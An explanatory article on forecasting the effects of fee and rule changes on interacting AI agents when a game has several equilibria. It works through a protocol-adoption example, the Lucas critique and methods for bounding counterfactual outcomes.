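# Predicting how interacting AI agents respond to policy changes when several equilibria are possible

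## Why does a rule change have no single predicted effect when several equilibria exist?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person or company and chooses its own steps towards it, such as buying advertising space or quoting prices. Many agents now work alongside agents that belong to other people, and the best action for one often depends on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions, is the standard way to describe where such a system settles. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the best result, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

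When a system has exactly one equilibrium under each rule, a forecaster can predict the effect of a rule change by comparing the old equilibrium with the new one. But some systems have several equilibria. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and wanting to avoid a crash does not determine which side they choose. If several equilibria are possible under the new rule, the comparison has no single answer because the forecaster does not know which one the agents will reach.

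Several equilibria can arise when actions are strategic complements, meaning that each agent wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. For example, a messaging standard is more worth using when more people use it. Cooper (2002), in *Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria*, notes that in games where all agents have the same payoffs, complementarity is necessary for there to be more than one equilibrium in which everybody does the same thing.

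Actions are strategic substitutes when each agent wants to do less as the others do more. These games can also have several equilibria, but ones in which the agents take different actions. de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, describes two firms, such as airlines, each deciding whether to enter a market. If the market can support only one of them, there are two equilibria, one with each firm as the entrant, so the model predicts that one firm will enter but not which one.

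An equilibrium is stable if the agents' adjustments return the system to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if they move the system further away. The selection rule is whatever determines which of several equilibria the agents play. It might be habit, a public announcement or an accident of timing, and it cannot be worked out from the payoffs alone.

### New rules, new prices and new models

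Trading programs that react to one another can cause flash crashes. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) mention in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that these crashes motivate regulation such as trading curbs, which halt or restrict trading on an exchange after a sharp fall. The same curb is compatible with both calm trading and a rush to sell, because it affects each program partly through what the others do. A program has no reason to hurry if the others trade calmly as the price nears the limit, but if they rush to sell before the halt, it does best to sell even sooner.

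In August 2026, Kalshi, a US exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, began charging makers on parlays, which are bets that combine several events (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*). Makers post standing offers for other traders to accept, and trading firms generally use software to do this. The charge makes posting offers less profitable for every maker, but how many withdraw depends on how they respond to one another. When rivals leave, a maker may stay because it can quote wider margins, or it may leave too because a market with few offers attracts few customers. The makers' decisions to stay are substitutes in the first case and complements in the second, so the size of the charge alone is not enough to predict how many will leave.

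A model update replaces the language model that runs the agents, and its effect can depend on the opinions the agents already hold. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on groups of 50 agents, all running the same model. At each step, one agent saw the others' current opinions and stated which of two opposed opinions it supported. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and a choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly divided ended close to unanimity for the first opinion. Groups that started with nine agents in ten on the second opinion almost always stayed with it. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the same choice, groups moved towards the first opinion from every starting point. Swapping Gemma for Llama would therefore have changed little in a group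 that already held the first opinion, but would have completely reversed a group that held the second.

### A hundred agents and a fee

Suppose that each of 100 agents chooses whether to adopt a shared protocol such as Google's Agent2Agent, a common format that lets agents from different developers work together. An agent that adopts gets a payoff equal to the share of the other 99 agents that adopt, minus a fee *c*, while an agent that doesn't adopt gets 0.

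If all 100 agents adopt, each earns 1 − *c*, which is more than 0 for any fee below 1, so no agent gains by dropping out. If none adopts, an agent that adopted alone would pay the fee, have nobody to exchange messages with, and earn −*c*, so no agent gains by joining. "All adopt" and "none adopt" are thus both equilibria for any fee between 0 and 1.

No fixed split between adopters and non-adopters can last. At a fee of 0.6, adopting pays only if at least 60 of the other 99 agents adopt. If exactly 60 agents have adopted, each adopter sees 59 others adopting (59.6%) and would gain by leaving, while each non-adopter sees 60 (60.6%) and would gain by joining. In the one other equilibrium, every agent adopts at random with a probability equal to the fee, so adopting and not adopting pay the same on average. This equilibrium is unstable because every agent does better to adopt for certain if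 the probability rises slightly above the fee, and not to adopt if it falls slightly below.

Cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the number of fellow adopters that an agent needs from 60 to 40 and raises what each agent earns under universal adoption from 0.4 to 0.6, but both equilibria remain. All the agents are better off when all adopt, but no single agent can bring that about. Cooper calls ending up in the worse of two such equilibria a coordination failure, and stresses that the waste is social, not individual, because each agent is doing the best it can given what the others do.

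### Agents that respond by degrees

Exact best responses make the agents' behaviour very abrupt. At a fee of 0.6 an agent adopts for certain when 60 others do and never when 59 do. Real agents differ in their circumstances, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. In a graded version of the example, when a share *m* of the agents adopts, each agent adopts with probability

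P(*m*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*m* − *c*))).

The probability that an agent adopts is 50% when the share equals the fee, 73% when the share is 0.1 above the fee, and 27% when it is 0.1 below. The formula also fits the definition of equilibrium above, because it describes agents' exact best responses when each has a small, random gain or loss from adopting that the others cannot see.

In equilibrium, the share that adopts must equal the adoption probability it produces, so P(*m*) = *m*. A value of *m* that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point, and on a graph it lies where the S-shaped curve P(*m*) crosses the diagonal. No simple formula gives the fixed points, but repeated substitution quickly finds the outer two. With a fee of 0.6 and universal adoption (*m* = 1), the formula for P(*m*) gives 98.2%. Substituting 98.2% gives 97.9%, and after a few more rounds the figure settles at 97.8%.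 For *m* = 0 the formula gives 0.25%, which hardly changes with further substitution. A share of 60% produces a probability of only 50%, while a share of 70% produces 73%, so a third fixed point lies between them, at about 67%.

The equilibria at a fee of 0.4 mirror those at 0.6, because swapping adopters with non-adopters and *c* with 1 − *c* leaves the formula unchanged.

| Fee | Lower equilibrium (stable) | Middle equilibrium (unstable) | Upper equilibrium (stable) |
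|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25% | 67% | 97.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 33% | 99.7% |

The percentages are averages. An adoption rate of 0.25% among 100 agents means that each agent adopts with a probability of 1 in 400, so most of the time no agent has adopted.

The middle equilibrium is unstable when agents repeatedly respond to the share they last saw. At a fee of 0.6, if adoption starts at 70%, slightly above the middle equilibrium, it rises to 73%, then 79%, 87% and 94%, and approaches 97.8%. If it starts at 65%, slightly below, it falls to 62%, 56%, 39% and 11%, and then to less than 1%. In general, a small disturbance to an equilibrium shrinks with each round of responses if the slope of the curve there is below 1, and grows if the slope is above 1. The slope at an equilibrium is 10*m*(1 − *m*), which is about 2.2 at the middle equilibrium, 0.22 at 97.8% and 0.03 at 0.25%.

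Brock and Durlauf (2001) studied this family of models for human choices in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* and showed that several equilibria can exist once the pull of other people's behaviour exceeds a threshold. In the protocol example, the coefficient 10 measures that pull, and the threshold is 4. The curve's steepest slope is a quarter of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 4 or less keeps the slope at or below 1, and the curve can cross the diagonal only once, whatever the fee.

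Some evidence suggests that language models respond this way. De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to support an opinion at each level of support among the others, for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Almost all the results fitted a single S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, one for the strength of conformity, β, and one for the model's own bias, *h*. Their formula uses a scale from −1 to 1 instead of the shares in the protocol example, but the two formulas are algebraically the same. The coefficient 10 corresponds to β = 2.5, and the fee cut from 0.6 to 0.4 corresponds to a shift in bias from −0.2 to +0.2. The agents in these experiments stated opinions and had no fee to pay or payoff to earn, so the results support the shape of the curve but are weak evidence of how steep it would be for agents with money at stake.

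The steepness differs between models. In 2024 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of 50 agents chose between two options with no reason to prefer either. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that changing the model can change the number of equilibria as well as their position.

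Suppose the fee falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when adoption is at 0.25%. Adoption could then settle at 2.2%, a very small change, or at 99.7%, which is nearly everyone. Both are stable equilibria for the same 100 agents at a fee of 0.4.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Records of how the agents responded to earlier fees can mislead, even in systems with a single equilibrium, for reasons Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time relied on large statistical models of the economy. Forecasters estimated a model's parameters from past data, then used the same parameters to predict the effects of a different policy. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise the decision rules of households and firms. Those rules depend on what people expect, which depends on policy, so a change of policy changes the parameters too.

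Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and output. In his model, firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in demand for its own product. While average inflation stays constant, output is regularly higher in years of higher inflation. But a policy of permanently higher inflation would not keep output higher, because firms would come to expect the new rate and output would return to its usual level. The past relation, though real, is therefore useless for judging that policy. Lucas accepted that models based on such relations could forecast well over short periods, but argued that this success was no evidence of their value for comparing policies.

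The same problem arises in the protocol example. Suppose the fee has moved between 0.59 and 0.61 for a year while adoption has stayed close to zero. In the records, adoption would be about 0.03 percentage points higher when the fee was 0.01 lower. Extending that line to a fee of 0.4 gives a forecast of roughly 0.8%, which is not an equilibrium at that fee. Adoption was low partly because of the fee and partly because each agent was responding to near-universal refusal by the others, which may not continue after a large cut.

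Lucas's remedy was to estimate how decision rules depend on policy. He thought this was feasible when authorities change policy through rules that people discuss and understand, but hopeless when they act unannounced and without a pattern. For the 100 agents, the remedy would mean learning the formula P(*m*) instead of the straight line. The formula is an improvement because it gives the correct equilibria at the new fee, but it gives three of them and doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

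A model with several equilibria and no rule for selecting among them gives no probabilistic prediction, even when the value of every parameter is known. Economists call such a model incomplete, as defined in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models* (Epstein, Kaido and Seo, 2015). An incomplete model need not be wrong or contradictory, so *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) distinguishes incomplete models from incoherent ones. The standard reference on the difficulty of prediction with several equilibria is *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Jovanovic, 1989).

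In Jovanovic's example, two players each decide whether to take part in some activity, and Cooper works through a version that closely resembles the protocol. The cost of taking part varies from period to period and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Taking part brings a benefit λ if the other player also takes part and nothing otherwise. Both players staying out is always an equilibrium, and when the cost is below λ, both taking part is also an equilibrium. A researcher who wants to estimate λ sees who takes part in each period but doesn't see the cost.

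The selection rule determines what the researcher can learn about λ. If the players always stay out, the data contain no information about λ. If they take part whenever that is an equilibrium, the share of periods in which they do so equals λ. If they take part in only a fraction *q* of those periods, the share equals *q* times λ, and the researcher cannot separate *q* from λ using the data. For example, if they take part in 30% of periods, λ might be 0.3, with the players taking part every time they can, or 0.6, with the players taking part half the time they can. Even if *q* stayed the same, a new charge of 0.1 on taking part would reduce participation to 20% of periods in the first case and to 25% in the second. A change that made the players take part every time they could would leave participation at 30% in the first case and double it to 60% in the second.

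A theory with several equilibria can still have testable content, although critics of such models have argued otherwise. The participation example rules out periods in which one player takes part alone, so a researcher who saw many such periods could reject it. Any participation also shows that λ is above zero, which means the players' actions are complements. The airline example is more informative. When the two firms' entry decisions are substitutes, both equilibria have the same number of entrants, and de Paula describes how economists have used that number to estimate firms' payoffs without a theory of which firm enters.

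Knowing the payoffs does not reveal the selection rule, and it is doubtful whether even a well-estimated rule would still hold after a policy change. De Paula quotes the economists Steven Berry, Ariel Pakes and Michael Ostrovsky, who warn that their own method uses data to identify the equilibrium that firms played in the past but cannot identify "the equilibrium that would follow the introduction of a new policy". One reason, which de Paula takes from the game theorist Roger Myerson, is that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them all to expect it, and so to play it. A publicly announced fee cut may do this, whatever the agents did before.

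More data of the same kind may not help. Statistical methods usually assume that averages over many markets or periods settle at a fixed value. Epstein and colleagues point out that a researcher who does not know how selection works has no basis for that assumption. The unknown influences on selection may differ between markets or link them. A hundred earlier fee cuts in other systems would then be a poor guide to the next one, even if every system had the same payoffs.

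The problem also appears in studies of real markets. De Paula describes a study by Patrick Bajari and colleagues of stock analysts' ratings of companies before and after Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, opened a series of investigations into analysts' conflicts of interest. The estimated model had several equilibria for the period before the investigations, and in one of them ratings were much more optimistic than in the equilibrium that followed. A forecaster using payoff estimates from the earlier period would have had more than one possible starting point, even before accounting for the effect of the investigations.

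Even a forecaster who knows the fee, the payoffs and the exact response curve for the 100 agents can't rule out either 2.2% or 99.7%. Choosing between them requires an assumption about which equilibrium the agents will reach. Without that assumption, the forecaster can get at most a range from the model.

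## What can be forecast if nothing is assumed about which equilibrium is played?

A forecaster who doesn't assume which equilibrium will be played can still find every equilibrium under the new policy and report the range of outcomes they allow. In economics, the identified set is the set of all outcomes consistent with the data and the assumptions. Its width depends partly on the exact question, especially on whether the agents know about the policy change when they decide how to behave.

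### Changes that agents can and cannot adapt to

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to state such questions precisely, using causal games. These are diagrams in which nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows show what directly influences what. Ordinary causal diagrams need a fixed rule for how each variable responds to the variables before it, but an agent chooses its decision rule based on the payoffs and the rules it expects others to follow.

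Hammond and colleagues therefore add a second layer to the diagram. It has a node for each decision rule and a node for the probabilities behind each chance event and payoff, and its arrows show what each decision rule depends on. They also specify which rules an agent might adopt given the other rules and the probabilities, such as all of its best responses. Since an agent may have more than one best response, and each agent's rule depends on the others', the diagram can have several solutions. When each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the solutions are the equilibria of the game.

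An intervention on the second layer comes before the agents choose their decision rules, so they can adapt to it. To find its effect, a forecaster changes the game and then solves for the new equilibria. An intervention on the original layer comes after the agents have fixed their rules, so the forecaster solves the game first and then makes the change, holding the rules constant. Hammond and colleagues call these interventions pre-policy and post-policy, where "policy" means an agent's decision rule, not a government policy.

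In one worked example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees that decision, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. In some equilibria the worker never goes and expects a payoff of 5. In others the worker always goes and expects 3.5. There is also one in which a hard-working worker sometimes goes and a lazy one never does, with an expected payoff of 4.

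Suppose a lottery now sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it can no longer infer anything about temperament from a degree, and the hiring system does best to offer everyone a job. The worker's expected payoff can then only be 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, the hiring system keeps its old rule, and the worker's expected payoff could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on which equilibrium the two had been playing. In this case, letting the agents adapt makes the outcome easier to forecast, because the change leaves them only one sensible response.

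If the agents have a fixed list of protocols that their developers rarely revise, cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 at first saves each adopter 0.2 and leaves adoption unchanged. If the agents check the fee before each decision, adoption has to settle at an equilibrium for a fee of 0.4. The same cut can therefore count as post-policy for a month and as pre-policy once the developers have updated their software.

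A question about a game with several equilibria must also specify "in every equilibrium" or "in some equilibrium". In the graded example with a fee of 0.4, at least 2% of the agents adopt in every equilibrium, and more than half adopt in some equilibria but not all. A statement that is true in every equilibrium is a forecast that needs no selection rule, whereas one that is true only in some describes a possibility. Hammond and colleagues also let the forecaster assign probabilities to the equilibria, but those probabilities are an assumption about which equilibrium is played.

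### The range for the fee cut

If we assume nothing about which equilibrium the agents play, they could be at either stable equilibrium before the cut from 0.6 to 0.4 and at either one after it.

| Adoption before the cut | Change if adoption settles at 2.2% | Change if adoption settles at 99.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | about +2 points | about +99 points |
| 97.8% | about −95 points | about +2 points |

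The effect of the fee cut therefore lies between about −95 and +99 percentage points. Adoption can collapse after the cut even if every agent responds correctly to the others, because an agent that expects the others to leave does better to leave too, despite the lower fee. Both the lowest and the highest equilibrium rise when the fee falls, as is typical of strategic complements, but a particular system can still move either way.

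The forecaster can usually see current adoption, which removes one row of the table. If adoption is at 0.25%, the effect is either +2 or +99 points. If the forecaster also assumes that the agents stay on the same branch, meaning at whichever equilibrium they started, lower or upper, the effect is about +2 points in either case. This assumption about equilibrium selection, rather than the observed level of adoption, rules out the 99-point rise.

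The possible effects on a single system are separate values, but the average effect over many systems can fall anywhere between them. If a share *q* of systems that start at 0.25% adoption move to the upper equilibrium, average adoption rises by about 2 + 97.5*q* percentage points. A forecast of a 50-point rise would therefore be wrong for any one system, though it could be right for the average of a thousand.

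### Finding the lowest and highest outcomes

The protocol example has one unknown, so a forecaster can find all its equilibria from a graph. A market with dozens of firms, each setting several prices, may have equilibria that nobody knows how to list. *Bounding Outcomes in Counterfactual Analysis* (Reguant and Pareschi, 2023) describes a way to bound an outcome, such as total emissions, without listing the equilibria. A computer finds the outcome's minimum and maximum over all behaviour that satisfies the equilibrium conditions. This takes two optimisations, however many equilibria there are.

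They illustrate the idea with two cement producers facing a carbon tax, one large and dirty, the other smaller and cleaner. At low to medium taxes, up to about $22, either plant might be the one that closes, and emissions differ substantially between the two cases. If the range of emissions under the new tax does not overlap the range under the old one, the forecaster knows the direction of the effect without knowing which plant will close. If the ranges overlap, the direction may depend on which equilibrium is played.

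The same calculation can show that a different policy has less uncertain effects. In the cement example, a $20 tax combined with a $16 subsidy on output cuts emissions to the lowest level possible under a $10 tax alone. The subsidy favours the clean plant because it does not depend on emissions, and under the combined policy the dirty plant leaves in every equilibrium.

The computation is difficult because equilibrium conditions are usually curved. Standard optimisation software can stop at a point that is lower than its neighbours but not the lowest overall, and the forecaster would then report too narrow a range. Reguant and Pareschi enclose each curve between straight-line segments above and below it, using whole-number variables to record which segment applies. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which software can search all the possibilities systematically.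 Every equilibrium satisfies the loosened conditions, but so do some patterns that are not equilibria, so the computed range may be too wide but never too narrow.

Because every equilibrium satisfies the loosened conditions, the forecaster can tighten the range without losing any. The software first finds the lowest and highest value of each price or quantity that these conditions allow. The forecaster then redraws the segments over that smaller interval, where they fit the curve more closely, and can repeat both steps to tighten the range further. If the software runs out of time after finding at least one solution, it still reports how far the true extreme could be from the best value it has found, and the forecaster can widen the range by that amount. If an exhaustive search finds nothing that satisfies the loosened conditions, the game has no equilibrium.

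In the protocol example, a rough estimate of the response curve gives almost the same forecast as an exact one. Suppose the forecaster knows the curve at a fee of 0.4 only to within 5 percentage points. The lower equilibrium could then be anywhere from 0% to about 9.5%, and the upper one from about 94.6% to 100%. The overall range grows only from 2.2–99.7% to 0–100%, because almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach.

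### When the payoffs are uncertain too

Forecasters rarely know the payoffs and have to estimate them from behaviour. When several equilibria are possible, many payoffs may fit the data, as in Jovanovic's participation example. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) uses a "counterfactual predictive distribution set" to combine this uncertainty with uncertainty about which equilibrium is played.

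The forecaster starts with one set of payoff estimates that fits the data and randomly draws values for the unrecorded influences on payoffs, such as a firm's private costs. For that draw, the forecaster finds all the equilibria under the new rule and includes every mixture of them, since the selection rule could be any lottery over equilibria. Repeating the draw many times gives a distribution of sets of outcomes. The forecaster then repeats the whole procedure for every other set of payoffs that fits the data. Finally, the forecaster accounts for the statistical error from having a limited sample.

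The result gives upper and lower limits on how often an outcome happens. Suppose other agents' behaviour has only a weak influence in half of a large group of protocol systems, with a coefficient of 2 instead of 10. The systems in that half have only one equilibrium, at about 60% adoption when the fee is 0.4. Majority adoption must therefore happen in half of the group and could happen in all of it, and average adoption across the group lies between 31% and 80%.

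Kline and Tamer prove that their set is sharp, meaning that it contains exactly the distributions of outcomes consistent with the model and the estimated payoffs. A forecaster who finds the range too wide can therefore narrow it only with new data or a further assumption.

Using correlated equilibrium keeps the calculation manageable. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, like a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation. Correlated equilibria include all mixtures of ordinary equilibria and some other patterns of play, and linear programming can find the extremes quickly. In one application, correlated equilibrium gave almost the same ranges as ordinary equilibria in which firms do not randomise.

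Kline and Tamer applied the method to US airline routes in the last quarter of 2023. They treated low-cost carriers, such as Southwest and JetBlue, as one player and all other airlines as another, each deciding whether to serve a route. For routes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of market size, they estimated what would happen if entry became more profitable for one group or if one group disappeared. They set the extra profit equal to the highest estimate of what a carrier gains from a market of above-median size.

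| Change | Routes served by low-cost carriers | Routes with no service |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the data | 43.5% | 16.1% |
| No change | 34.8–61.0% | 6.2–25.9% |
| Entry more profitable for low-cost carriers | 58.1–84.5% | 3.0–17.4% |
| Entry more profitable for other airlines | 33.3–60.6% | 1.4–12.1% |
| No other airlines | 36.0–76.4% | 23.6–64.0% |
| No low-cost carriers | 0% | 9.3–34.7% |

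Low-cost carriers served 43.5% of routes in the observed data. With a subsidy to them, the model gives a range of 58.1–84.5%, so even the lowest figure is a rise of almost 15 points. Comparing the subsidy range with the model's range under no change, 34.8–61.0%, does not establish that the subsidy would increase entry, because the two overlap slightly. But the no-change range includes equilibria and payoffs that would have produced different data from those observed. As in the fee example, knowing where the system started rules out some of the possibilities.

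The ranges in the table are wide, but they are enough to help a government choose between the two subsidies. A government that wanted fewer routes without service could rely on a subsidy to the other airlines, since the highest figure in that range, 12.1%, is below the observed 16.1%. A subsidy to low-cost carriers might also reduce the number of routes without service, or might increase it slightly.

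Some of the width of the forecast range comes from uncertainty about payoffs rather than from having several equilibria. With the other airlines gone, each route has a single decision-maker, so there is no selection problem, but the forecast for low-cost carriers still runs from 36.0% to 76.4% because the data leave the payoffs uncertain. In the protocol example, the payoffs are known exactly, so selection accounts for all of the uncertainty. A forecaster should find out which source of uncertainty is larger before deciding whether to collect more data on payoffs or to study how agents select an equilibrium.

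Some decisions need a single number. Kline and Tamer cite Jun and Pinkse (2020) on how to justify a single prediction in two-firm entry games. One possible method is maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. At a fee of 0.4, this method assigns each of the two stable equilibria a probability of one half, so predicted average adoption is 51%. That average may be reasonable for planning across many systems, but no single system would settle near it.

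### When earlier data can replace a selection rule

A much more precise forecast is possible if some systems already operate under the new rule. To predict adoption when the fee falls to 0.4, the forecaster could look up average adoption among systems that already charge 0.4. Labour economists use this approach, called decomposition, to predict, for example, how a higher minimum wage would affect wage inequality. Decomposition gives the same answer as a full analysis of the new equilibria under conditions set out in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2026). These conditions matter because decomposition extends a past relation to a new policy, which seems to invite Lucas's objection.

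The policy must change only something that all the agents can observe and that affects their payoffs, such as a tax or a published fee. The new values must lie within the range in the data. In the simplest version, the fee must also be unrelated to unrecorded differences between the systems. If each game has only one equilibrium, these conditions are enough to forecast the policy's effect. Lucas's objection then no longer applies, because the data already record how agents behave when they know the fee is 0.4.

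When there are several equilibria, Canen and Song need one more condition, which they call invariance of the selection rule. If the same circumstances allow the same equilibria before and after the policy, the agents must choose among those equilibria with the same probabilities. For example, a system whose fee has just fallen to 0.4 must select its equilibrium in the same way as a system that had a fee of 0.4 all along. The probabilities may differ between fees, and the forecaster does not need to know them because the data already reflect them.

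When the policy takes some systems outside the range of the data, the forecast becomes an interval. If 20% of systems would have a fee that nobody has charged before, their adoption could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the interval for average adoption is 20 points wide. For the protocol whose fee had only varied between 0.59 and 0.61, a cut to 0.4 takes every system outside the range, and the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

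Canen and Song argue that the invariance condition is natural, because if behaviour changed while the equilibria stayed the same, the cause would have to lie outside the game. They add that many economists already rely on it implicitly, for example when they assume that firms play the most profitable equilibrium both before and after a policy. But they accept that the condition is "not innocuous" and consider it most reasonable for small changes. In their simulations, violating it pushed the true outcome outside the forecast interval, though only slightly when the policy change was small.

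A public announcement of the fee cut or an update to the AI agents' underlying language model could violate the condition, because either can change which equilibrium the agents reach without changing any payoff. The condition also fails if the agents' past behaviour affects their next choice.

A numerical example shows how much history could matter. Suppose 20% of the systems with a fee of 0.6 are at the upper equilibrium, compared with 70% of those with a fee of 0.4. Average adoption is about 20% in the first group and 70% in the second. If the invariance condition holds, cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 in the first group should raise its average adoption to about 70%, a gain of about 51 points. But if every system stays on its branch, only 20% will be at the upper equilibrium afterward, and average adoption will rise by only about 2 points. Both forecasts use the same data and payoffs,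 and both rest on assumptions that sound reasonable.

Canen and Song exclude from the method any policy that adds or removes players, such as a merger, or changes the available actions, such as a new auction format or the end of a welfare programme. Past data cannot show how often agents would choose an option that did not exist, or what they would do instead if an existing option were removed. The method therefore applies to a new fee for an existing protocol, but not to the introduction of a competing protocol.

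Canen and Song tested the approach on the 2014 repeal of the Wright Amendment, a US law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport. Using only data from before the repeal, they predicted which airlines would enter the affected routes, and they report that the predictions did well for Southwest and United. This is encouraging because their model of airline entry has several equilibria. But the result covers only one repeal and two airlines, and it does not show that equilibrium selection would be equally steady among software agents that can all change their behaviour on the same day.

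### Agents that make small mistakes

The ranges so far assume that every agent plays an exact best response. Real agents make mistakes, and a forecaster's description of their payoffs is never quite right. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) extends the range to cover both problems. Its setting is a platform with data on what agents did under the old rules but not on their preferences. An advertising exchange, for example, may have records of bids but not of what each advertisement was worth to the bidder.

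The usual method is to infer the preferences that would make each recorded action a best response, then solve for the equilibrium under the new rules. Peysakhovich and colleagues instead allow actions that are slightly worse than best responses. They pair each recorded action with a possible preference and a possible action under the new rules. A set of these pairings counts as an approximate equilibrium if, given its assigned preference, no agent loses more than a small amount ε by taking either its recorded action under the old rules or its new action under the new rules, compared with the best action available. The forecast is the range of revenue, or whatever else the platform cares about, from the worst approximate equilibrium to the best.

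Their algorithm searches for the two ends separately. For the worst case it works as follows:

1. Assign a random preference and a random new action to every recorded action.
2. For each recorded action, list all the pairs of preference and new action that keep both losses at or below ε, given the average of what the algorithm has assigned to the others so far.
3. From each list, choose the pair that makes the outcome worst.
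4. Update the averages and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

For the best case, the algorithm chooses the pair that makes the outcome best. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that if the algorithm converges, it has reached an approximate equilibrium whose outcome no change to a single record could clearly make worse (or better, in the best-case search). They do not prove that it always converges, and changing several records together might lead to a more extreme outcome. The range it finds can therefore be too narrow, whereas the range from Reguant and Pareschi's method can be too wide but not too narrow.

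There is probably no fast, exact method for the general problem. In the preprint of *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that computing the range exactly is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general algorithm. This holds even with only two records and only one possible preference for each. They show that a program that could compute the range could also find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in any game, which was already known to be NP-hard. The difficulty therefore comes from searching among multiple equilibria and would remain even if the forecaster knew every preference. Small cases can still be solved exactly.

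One of their experiments used 1,000 simulated bids from a two-bidder auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder's value for the item was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium each bids half its value. The forecaster wants to predict revenue if the winner paid the second-highest bid instead. With exact best responses and no minimum price, that revenue is one third.

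Peysakhovich and colleagues then allowed errors of up to 0.01, about 4% of the winner's average gain. A bidder that underbids by Δ reduces its own gain by only Δ²/2, because it rarely loses an auction by underbidding, and it would have gained little from the auctions it does lose. But if every bidder underbids by Δ, revenue also falls by Δ. An error of 0.01 therefore allows revenue to fall by √0.02, or about 0.14, more than 40% of the original forecast. If the bidders were also making errors in the recorded auctions, the forecaster will have misjudged their values, which can lower revenue by a similar amount again.

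The protocol example is much less sensitive to these errors. At a fee of 0.4, an agent that adopts alone loses 0.4, and an agent that leaves when everyone else has adopted gives up 0.6. Errors of 0.01 are too small to explain either choice, so "all adopt" and "none adopt" remain the extremes. The protocol's range is wide because the agents can coordinate on either of two very different outcomes, whereas the auction's is wide because each bidder loses very little by changing its behaviour a lot.

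The forecast also depends on how much people's choices under the old rules reveal about their preferences. In an experiment on school choice, three students who all preferred the same school applied under the Boston mechanism, which gives as many students as possible their first choice. Some listed their second choice first because it was safer. Honest students with different preferences could have submitted the same applications. The predicted effect of switching to a system that rewards honesty, in which students choose in random order, was therefore either a 26% increase in truthful applications or no increase. Forecasts for the opposite switch were far more precise because the honest applications had already revealed the students' preferences.

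The preprint describes a similar asymmetry for auctions with a minimum price. Bidders whose values are below the minimum never win, whatever they bid, so a forecaster can't infer their values from their bids. If the minimum is 0.5, the forecast is fairly precise for a higher minimum but very wide for a lower one. Standard estimation would still produce a single figure for the lower minimum by picking arbitrarily among values that fit the data equally well, and the forecaster might mistake that figure for a precise prediction.

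The method still requires assumptions. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the range of values they allowed bidders to have, and when they raised the upper limit, the algorithm assigned some bidders implausibly high values. They also assume that agents make only small mistakes, although people sometimes make large, systematic ones. As an extension, they suggest assuming only no-regret learning, in which agents do at least as well in the long run as they would have with the best single fixed action. This assumption also gives a set of outcomes instead of one.

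### Choosing a fee without a selection rule

Even when the range of possible outcomes is too wide to predict which will occur, it can be enough to choose between rules. Suppose the protocol's operator collects the fee from each of the 100 agents that adopts, and is considering cutting it to either 0.4 or 0.3. At 0.3, the curve P(*m*) crosses the diagonal only once, near the top.

| Fee | Stable adoption levels | Average revenue |
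|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25% or 97.8% | 0.15 or 59 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% or 99.7% | 0.9 or 40 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 30 |

An operator that wants the highest possible revenue would keep the fee at 0.6, and one that wants the highest worst-case revenue would choose 0.3. Neither needs to estimate how the agents select an equilibrium. Cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.3 is also certain to raise adoption, by about 2 points if the agents start at the upper equilibrium and by nearly 100 points if they start at the lower one.

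This certainty depends on the response curve rather than the selection rule. If agents responded slightly more strongly to each other's behaviour, with a coefficient of 12 instead of 10, there would be a second stable equilibrium at a fee of 0.3, with only about 4.5% of agents adopting. The operator's worst-case revenue would then be about 1.3 instead of 30. An error in the curve that hardly matters for the forecast at 0.4 could therefore make the forecast at 0.3 badly wrong, because the guarantee at 0.3 depends on there being only one equilibrium.

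## When can the direction of a change be predicted?

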